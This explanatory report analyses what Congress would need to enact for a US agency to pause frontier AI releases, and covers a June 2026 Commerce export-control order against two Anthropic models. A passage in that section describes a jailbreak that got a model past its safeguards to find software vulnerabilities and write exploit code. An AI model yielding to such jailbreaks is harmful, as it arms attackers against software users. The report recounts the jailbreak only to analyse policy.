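# What Congress would have to enact for a US agency to pause a frontier AI release

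## What an objection window is and what an agency needs to run one

An objection window is a fixed period that begins when a company notifies the government of something it plans to do. During that period, the company must wait and a regulator may object. American law has used objection windows for decades, including for large mergers, new chemicals and trials of new drugs. No federal statute applies one to artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, a developer can generally release a new AI model in the United States without first telling a federal agency, and no agency has a general power to make the developer wait.

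Proposals to change this apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The main bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training, and each adds its own conditions.

### One release, step by step

Suppose Congress has enacted a 45-day objection window and put an agency in charge of it. A developer called Calder finishes a frontier model and, on 1 March, files a notice containing a description of the model, its safety test results and a release plan. The filing starts the standstill, a statutory ban on releasing the model while the window is open. Calder may keep testing and repairing the model, but it may not sell access to it or publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who downloads them run it. If Calder releases the model early, it breaks the law, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

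The Office has until 15 April to object. If it objects on 31 March because Calder's own tests suggest that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, the ban continues after the window closes. The statute then has to provide for Calder's next step, which might be to strengthen its safeguards and file again, ask for a hearing, or go to court.

If the Office does nothing before the deadline, the statute's default rule determines what happens. Congress could let Calder release on 16 April, or it could keep the ban in place until the Office acts. That choice decides who bears the consequences when the agency is slow or short-staffed. An Office with ten engineers and forty pending notices will let through models nobody has examined if release is the default, but will halt forty releases without having found anything wrong with any of them if the ban is the default.

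Congress might leave out the default rule altogether, which would be bad for Calder. Courts do not usually strip an agency of its power because it acted late. In Brock v. Pierce County (1986), the Supreme Court let the Secretary of Labor pursue misspent grant money after he had missed a 120-day deadline, because Congress had attached no consequence to missing it. Calder could sue to make the Office decide, but it could not release its model just because 45 days had passed.

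The statute also needs rules for when the 45-day count starts and pauses. If the Office can reject a notice as incomplete, or pause the count whenever it asks a question, the 45 days can legally become 120.

### Licences, notifications and emergency orders

Under a licence, the company has to justify the release, whereas in an objection window the official has to find a reason to stop it before the window closes. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the company has to show that the medicine is safe and effective. If the agency never answers, the company cannot sell the medicine. An objection window is effectively a licence, though, if the ban on release continues until the agency acts.

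A notification requirement alone does not make a developer wait before releasing a model. President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. It did not give officials the power to hold back a model if they found something alarming in a report.

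An emergency order comes later than an objection window, once the danger has appeared. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, one of the bills pending in the House, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). There is a decent case for preferring this to a window, because officials act on an actual event rather than a forecast, and harmless models reach the market without delay. But some releases are irreversible. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't shut down the copies once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. That is the main reason for wanting the power to stop a release beforehand, and it is stronger for models with published weights than for those that customers reach over the internet.

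### Why the power has to come from Congress

A federal agency has only the powers over private companies that Congress gives it by statute, which lawyers call delegated authority. Outside those powers, it can only ask companies to cooperate. The Supreme Court said in Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC (1986) that an agency has no power to act until Congress confers it. A President cannot supply the missing power by executive order. When President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Court ruled against him in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952) because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. An executive order can direct how agencies use the authority they already hold, but it cannot give the Office the power to enforce a standstill against Calder.

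So the statute itself has to give the agency specific powers to require the notice, ban release during the objection window, extend the ban by objecting, and punish a company that does not comply. Authority over a related subject is not enough. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, publishes technical standards for AI but has no power to order a developer to follow them.

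The statute also needs a standard for what the Office must find before it may object. If the standard is that the model would substantially help a person build a biological weapon and its safeguards do not prevent this, Calder can see what to fix and a judge can check the Office's finding. Neither is possible if the Office need only find that the release would be unwise. The Constitution also requires Congress to give the agency at least an intelligible principle to guide its choices, rather than leave them entirely to the agency.

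Besides the power and the standard, the agency needs a deadline, a default rule for what happens if the deadline passes, and a fair procedure. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice of the reasons and a real chance to answer them. This is difficult for AI because the evidence against a model may come from classified tests, and Calder can hardly rebut a result it isn't allowed to see.

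The last requirement is court review, and its speed matters as much as access to it. For a product that competitors overtake within months, a 45-day window followed by two years of litigation amounts to a permanent ban.

### What the Administrative Procedure Act already provides

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) already provides part of this. It governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases and how courts review those actions, and it applies unless another statute overrides it.

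If Congress let the Office define which models need a notice, section 553, which covers rulemaking, would require the Office to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and explain the final version, unless an exception such as the one for good cause applied.

Section 554 covers adjudication, the deciding of individual cases. It guarantees a trial-like hearing only when another statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing. The official who presides does not answer to the agency's investigators. Unless Congress writes that requirement into the AI statute, the APA would entitle Calder to little more than prompt notice of the objection and a brief statement of the grounds.

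Under section 704, a court may normally review only final agency action. To be final under Bennett v. Spear (1997), an action must complete the agency's decision-making process and have legal consequences. An objection on the last day of the window would very likely qualify, while a letter asking Calder for more data very likely would not.

An agency's failure to object is harder to challenge in court than an objection. A utility's new rates, for example, take effect after 60 days unless the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission acts. In 2014 the commissioners split two to two over the results of a New England auction, and the rates took effect by default. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2016 that there was no agency action for it to review. Congress changed the statute in 2018 so that opponents can challenge such a deadlock. An AI statute that allowed release by default would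 raise the same problem for anyone who thought the Office had let a dangerous model through.

Under section 705, the agency may postpone the effect of its own decision while a court reviews it, and the court may do so to prevent irreparable injury. For a frontier model, both sides can claim such injury. Calder loses some of its lead over its rivals every week, and the Office cannot recall published weights even if it eventually wins. Congress could settle the matter in advance by providing that the ban continues until judgment.

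Under Section 706, a court must set aside a decision that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates the Constitution, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The last ground depends on whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its decision reasonably. The section also lets a court compel a decision that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, and Calder would sue on that basis if the Office failed to act on Calder's notice.

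None of this applies to the President's own acts, because the Supreme Court held in Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992) that the President is not an agency under the APA.

### The position in December 2026

The nearest thing to a federal review period is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order deals with the government's own cyber defences, but in section 3 Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. The director of the NSA decides which models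 are covered based on those measurements, so coverage depends on what a model can do, not on the computing power used to train it.

Those 30 days run before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", a group the developer would choose together with the government. Press accounts often say instead that they run before public release, which may come later still. The 30 days are also a maximum period of access, and the order does not require the developer to delay release during them. As far as this order is concerned, a developer that hands over its model on Monday and hears an objection on Tuesday may release it on Wednesday.

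Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. Section 5 adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. But section 3(c) does not bar the government from ever stopping a release. It only rules out section 3 as a source of authority for such requirements, and section 5 preserves any authority agencies have under existing statutes.

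Even the length of a voluntary review period was disputed. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, compared the signed order with a May draft that Trump had rejected. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order voluntary in form but noted that it sets up procedures, including a pre-release review window that the government manages. That describes the practice fairly, but the developer does not have to wait during the window.

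The framework is secret. On 4 August officials showed a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. She also reported that the government had worked closely with OpenAI before the July debut of GPT-5.6, and that Google had provided a cyber model ahead of its release. Developers do cooperate, but it is less clear that one would hold back a finished model at an official's request while a rival was about to launch. If the developer refused, the order would give the official no power to require a delay.

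On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the day's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Each company commits to four layers of oversight: monitoring of its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Business Standard noted in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify" the steps, according to the text in The Western Journal's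 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But a law that codified only these four layers would not create an objection window, because the auditor reports to the company's board and no official could hold a model back.

Later steps by the White House have not changed this. An executive order of the same day told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits, and called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. A definition might help Congress decide which models to cover, but it gives agencies no power over them. In October, Trump announced a new AI body, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, is to draw up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t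 leave workers behind*. If a plan included blocking a release, Clayton would still need a statute that allowed it.

One of the bills before Congress, the American AI Security Act of 10 November, would create a true objection window run largely by the NSA. Its Democratic sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The November elections improved the prospects for such bills but did not make any of them likely to become law soon. Democrats will hold majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities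 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law under divided government as uncertain. Until Congress acts, an administration that wants to stop a release has to use a power that Congress granted for another purpose, as this one did in June when it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models.

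## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, a letter that led it to withdraw its two newest models from every customer. The department relied on export-control law, which governs what people may send out of the United States or share with foreigners. The letter did not prohibit Americans from using the models, but they lost access too because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were American.

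### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguard good enough for a general release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its deployment (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

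The episode began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. This was a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The government learned of the report, and accounts of what happened next differ. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company refused. Anthropic did not mention any such request in its two public statements on the affair.

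At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, 2026) quoted its main sentence, which required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. That term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the export statute, a wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

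The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. A developer that had already verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The order's ability to stop a release inside the United States therefore depended on a gap in Anthropic's sign-up process that another company might not have.

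### Eighteen days of negotiation

On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his authority and evidence. A customer sued on 23 June.

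Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government had approved its users. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had also approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

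Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. He cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models (Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

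Commerce obtained those commitments by lifting an export restriction, but they are the sort of conditions a safety regulator might attach to a product licence. None of them concerns a user's country of residence or citizenship.

### The reasons each side gave

In the first letter, Lutnick gave foreign espionage as the reason for the order. He wrote that the models might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters. He did not set out the evidence. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

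Administration figures described a more serious problem. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office elsewhere in the department.

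Anthropic answered that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It ran the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, down to its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If those results are right, the order denied Chinese military intelligence a capability it could already get from a Chinese company.

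These are the company's own tests, though, and they address only part of the concern. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. An official who learns that one prompt gets through might reasonably ask what else would. Anthropic had said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and it based its case on layers of defence and on monitoring that would catch serious attacks. It then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would make the first letter harder to justify, because Fable 5 launched with the old safeguards.

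### How an export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the permanent statute that authorizes US controls on dual-use items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. BIS carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally, BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether their product is listed and whether its destination requires a licence.

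BIS can also act faster by sending one company an is-informed letter, stating that a named export now needs a licence. The letter is not public and takes effect without the notice and comment usually involved in a new regulation. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and they often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Nvidia received one as recently as 2025, as HSF Kramer noted in *License to model* (2026). Commerce had never before used one to cover every foreigner in the world.

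Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was 50 U.S.C. 4817, the part of the Act on "emerging and foundational technologies". Under subsection (a), the President runs a regular process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify technologies that are essential to national security and that certain existing controls do not already cover. Under subsection (b)(1), Commerce then controls these technologies, and it may use interim controls such as informing a person that a licence is required. Section 4817 therefore permits is-informed letters, but only for technologies identified through the subsection (a) process. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

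The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the regulations when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a foreign military's intelligence arm. It covers a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

The deemed-export rule, rather than either ground alone, explains why an engineer in San Francisco would need a licence to share a model with a foreign colleague in the same office. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a model's weights are controlled technology and Anthropic gives a copy to an employee in San Francisco who is a citizen of India, Anthropic has exported the weights to India.

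### Whether using a model means exporting it

The weights are the easy case because they are the model in usable form, and sending them to Berlin looks like sending any other file. But Fable's customers never received the weights. They sent prompts to Anthropic's servers, which ran the model and returned replies. The letter covers ordinary customers only if that exchange is an export or a release.

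Commerce's own past guidance, however, suggests that remote use of Fable falls outside export control. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Fable users do not see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

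Congress was also considering a bill on this question, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House passed it in January. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a judgment that Commerce needed more authority to control such use. One chamber's bill in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, but it shows that the House saw a gap in Commerce's authority.

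One argument for treating access as release is distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. If enough access lets a rival copy the model's abilities, Commerce can argue that access gives the technology away. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the regulations already deal with a similar case. Programmers can laboriously work back from a finished program, or object code, to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. The regulations have not treated handing over a product as a release just because someone might reconstruct the technology from it.

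It was also unclear exactly what Commerce was controlling. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say which item Fable or Mythos was necessary for. In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote a rule adding the weights of advanced models to the control list, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

### The missing identification process

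The House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public-notice process before treating the two models as an emerging technology. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) places that process in subsection (b) of section 4817, but it is in subsection (a). The question is still the right one, because if nobody had identified the technology, subsection (b)(1) gave Commerce no authority to impose an interim control on it.

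In July, Kessler told the committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required. State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, he said, but BIS does not need their formal approval before telling a company that it needs a licence. That is a fair account of how is-informed letters work under section 744.22, but it does not answer the objection under section 4817, in which Congress made identification by several agencies the first step.

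Commerce's November 2018 request for public comment on possible emerging technologies, which included artificial intelligence, would give the letter little support. Commerce was asking whether some part of the field should be controlled, not finding that two specific products are essential to national security. So the first ground looks weak, and the order has to rest mainly on the second, which applies to a handful of countries.

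### The best defence of the order

The government would have a stronger argument if it started with what Fable can write rather than with access to the model itself. Congress defined an export to include transmitting an item out of the country in any manner. If Fable sends working attack code to a user in Shanghai, information has crossed the border, and the regulations already control some technology for building intrusion software. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing before the text of the letter became public, called the authority facially plausible and thought the definition of technology arguably covered outputs like these. The old advisory opinions predate models that could produce such code on request.

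The risk of diversion can justify the order's worldwide scope. A Russian intelligence officer who wants to use Fable will not register from Moscow under his own name, so a rule that blocked only the listed countries would be easy to evade. Nobody can predict which reply will contain the dangerous code. Commerce can argue that if the filters can't be trusted, the only effective control is one that covers all foreign use until they can be. The order lasted 18 days, and Commerce relaxed it in stages as Anthropic produced fixes.

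This is a serious argument, but it supports a narrower letter than the one Lutnick signed, which required a licence for the models themselves and named no category of output. Commerce could have controlled only the weights and specified kinds of attack tool, and only for users in the listed countries and anyone likely to be acting for them. The argument does not explain why an accountant in Toronto needed a federal licence to tidy a spreadsheet with Fable. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the episode may be best understood as a contested safety intervention that used the wrong instrument, and that foreigners were caught because export control was the only tool immediately available. The terms on which Commerce lifted the order support that reading.

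Mayer Brown points to a more standard option: Commerce could have used 0Y521, a holding category in the control list, where BIS could publish the technical features that concern it and so notify every developer at once. This would have addressed the secrecy and the singling out of one company, but not the question of whether remote use is an export.

### What a court could have done

In 50 U.S.C. 4821, Congress exempted most functions under the export statute from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, including the arbitrary-and-capricious test. Without that exemption, Anthropic would have had a promising case. It could have argued that Commerce misread the export statute, ignored evidence that other models had the same abilities, and dropped its position on cloud software without explanation.

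The remaining option is to claim that an official acted ultra vires, meaning beyond the power the law gives, a claim courts have allowed since before the APA. The Supreme Court narrowed this route in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025), a dispute over a licence to store spent nuclear fuel. Texas and a landowner could not use the ordinary review statute because they had not been parties to the agency's proceeding, so they argued that the commission had no power to issue the licence. The Court did not allow the claim and said that such claims rarely succeed. The agency must have acted entirely in excess of its delegated powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute, and the claim is unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate way into court or has closed off all other forms of review.

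The arguments against Lutnick's letter are poorly suited to this test. The Act may well be better read as not treating remote access as an export, but that is an argument about the meaning of a word, and the Court said that an ordinary dispute over statutory authority is not enough. The challenger has to point to text in which Congress forbade Commerce to do this. The identification requirement comes closest, since Congress limited subsection (b)(1) to technologies that the process had identified. A judge could still call that a limit on a grant of power and not a prohibition, and the government could also rely on its other ground. Congress did write a clear prohibition into the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars the President from using his emergency economic powers to block "informational materials". A chatbot's replies arguably qualify, but Lutnick had not invoked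 that statute.

The federal appeals court in Washington had already rejected one ultra vires challenge under the export statute, in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put a Chinese spinning mill on its blacklist, the Entity List, over alleged forced labour, and the mill argued that the statute did not allow a listing on that ground. The statute gives Commerce a residual power to take any action necessary to carry out the export-control provisions, and it mentions human rights among its policy aims, as Midpage's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd* summarizes. The court upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction. That decision binds the trial court where a customer of Anthropic sued in June.

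Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon shows how little an ultra vires claim can add even when the government's case is weak. In February and March, the administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge in California called the record behind those actions "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic won on other claims but did not get summary judgment on its claim that the Pentagon had acted ultra vires.

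Courts are more likely to hear constitutional claims. The Supreme Court held in Webster v. Doe (1988) that a statute limiting judicial review does not bar constitutional claims unless Congress clearly says so. Anthropic could have argued that the order violated due process because it lost valuable business without notice or a hearing, or that the order restricted speech. A challenger might also have invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization for a power of vast significance, though it is uncertain how that doctrine would combine with the stricter test for ultra vires claims.

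Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its customer Legion LegalTech, which makes software for drafting and managing legal cases and employs developers in Canada, sued in the federal trial court in Washington. Legion argued that the order exceeded the export statute and that no existing export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) and TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Commerce lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped the suit, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order had lasted 18 days, and an order that short will usually end before a judge can rule on it.

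### The order measured against five requirements

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to stop releases, provided that a statute set out an open and even-handed process based on technical evidence. The order can be judged against the five things such a statute would have to supply.

The order only partly meets the criterion of explicit authority. Commerce has clear power over exports and a good claim to control the weights. It has no evident power over releases to Americans, and its power over foreigners' use of a hosted model is doubtful.

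The standard was an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which concerns who might obtain a product, not how dangerous it is. Anthropic could not have used it to work out which jailbreaks were tolerable, and the House members had to ask what would get the restriction lifted. The company later proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. Congress could build a usable standard from factors like these. A public standard would also have helped the government answer the suspicion that it was punishing a company it was already fighting in court. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities.

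The order had no deadline and was to last until Commerce replaced it. If Anthropic had applied for a licence, Commerce's regulations set 90 days for resolving the application or referring it to the President, but time spent waiting for information may not count, and a missed deadline does not produce a licence. The letter arrived three days after the launch, so there was no standstill before release, which was tolerable only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

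The order does badly on fair procedure. Anthropic got no written evidence and no chance to answer before the ban took effect. Commerce's regulations let a company appeal a BIS decision inside the department, but the appeal goes to the under secretary, Kessler, who would have been reviewing a letter signed by his boss. Courts could in theory hear constitutional claims and the rare ultra vires claim (that an agency exceeded its legal authority), but neither route was likely to produce a decision while the models were down.

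The export-control order still gave the government leverage over other developers. In July, a House member asked what would make the next laboratory cooperate. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers had now seen that BIS could restrict the spread of their models if they did not take the path set out in the President's June order. HSF Kramer had asked how voluntary that path was. The President's order authorises no licensing, but a developer that declines to show its model to the government now has to consider that Commerce may respond with a letter.

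## The major questions cases and the need for explicit authority

An administration that wanted to hold back a frontier model without new legislation would find several existing statutes with wording broad enough to cover a ban on release, but broad wording may not be enough. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion in 2022, in a case about coal. In 2026, the justices split three ways over the doctrine in a case about tariffs.

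### Coal plants and the word "system"

Under section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) works out how far existing power plants could cut their pollution by using the "best system of emission reduction", and the states write rules to match. Congress enacted the provision in 1970, but EPA used it only a handful of times before 2015. EPA based those limits on steps an operator could take to make a plant run more cleanly.

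In 2015 EPA read the word "system" more broadly. Under its Clean Power Plan, the best system still included burning coal more efficiently at coal plants, but it now also included shifting production from coal to gas, and from both to wind and solar. An operator could comply by running its plant less, investing in a wind farm or buying emission allowances. EPA set the limits so low that no existing coal plant could meet them without some step of this kind. It projected that coal would supply 27% of the country's electricity by 2030, down from 38% in 2014. The government expected the plan to cost billions of dollars and close dozens of coal plants.

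In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress had not given EPA this power. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, did not dispute that a shift to gas is a "system" in some sense, but he doubted that Congress was likely to have granted so much power in so vague a term. He gave several reasons. EPA had discovered the power in a little-used provision after decades of reading it narrowly. The power would have let one agency decide how much coal the country should burn, although EPA admitted that the transmission and storage of electricity lay outside its traditional expertise. Congress had also considered and rejected carbon-trading schemes like the one the plan would have produced.

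Roberts concluded that these signs made it a major questions case, so EPA needed clear authorization. He required more than a "merely plausible textual basis" (excerpted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2022). He called the word "system", taken out of context, "an empty vessel". He did not decide whether EPA must always confine itself to measures at individual plants.

Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress had chosen a broad word on purpose. Legislators know they can't foresee every problem, she said, so they leave room for an expert agency. She wrote that the Court "does not have a clue about how to address climate change" (quoted in The San Juan Daily Star). In her view, cutting pollution from power plants is EPA's ordinary job. She pointed out that market forces had already brought the industry to the plan's national target even though the rule never took effect,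 which makes it harder to call the rule transformative.

Lazarus (2024) makes a related complaint that, after Congress has deliberately used broad language, the Court in effect requires it to pass a second law before the agency may do anything important. That complaint has some force for AI, because a Congress that wants its statute to outlast the current generation of models has good reason to write broadly, and *West Virginia* makes that risky.

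### Tariffs and the words "regulate importation"

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the President economic powers once he declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. These include the power to "regulate" the "importation" of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and relied on those words to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), he used the tariffs in practice to pressure other countries over foreign policy.

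On 20 February 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against President Trump in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Roberts again wrote the opinion, but only part of it had a majority. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson, Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part on the ordinary meaning of the statute. IEEPA's nine verbs include "block", "prevent" and "prohibit", but tariffs and duties are not on the list. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The same verbs also apply to exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made the statute partly unconstitutional. Kagan wrote in a separate opinion that the nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction combine into 99 possible actions, and that none of the 98 besides regulating imports raises revenue.

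Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part in which Roberts applied the major questions doctrine. He stressed that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century and that the government itself put the effects in the trillions of dollars. He also noted that when Congress had delegated tariff power elsewhere, it had named the power and attached limits, such as a 15% cap, a 150-day maximum or a required investigation. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought this part unnecessary because the government already lost on an ordinary reading of the statute.

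The doctrine has more support than the three votes for that part suggest. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented with Justices Thomas and Alito, called himself a strong proponent of the doctrine and agreed that the tariffs were a major matter. He thought "regulate importation" was clear enough, partly because the Nixon administration had successfully defended a 10% tariff under the same words in an earlier statute. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), four separate opinions embrace the doctrine in different ways. So six of the nine justices accept that an agency needs clear authorization to exercise a major power in domestic regulation, and *West Virginia* remains a majority precedent.

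The administration had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress writes them to give the President room to act. Roberts replied that the Court had rejected nearly the same argument in Biden v. Nebraska (2023), when it struck down the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. He quoted a warning from the steel-seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), he suggested that courts should be sceptical when a President relies on an alleged emergency to take over Congress's powers.

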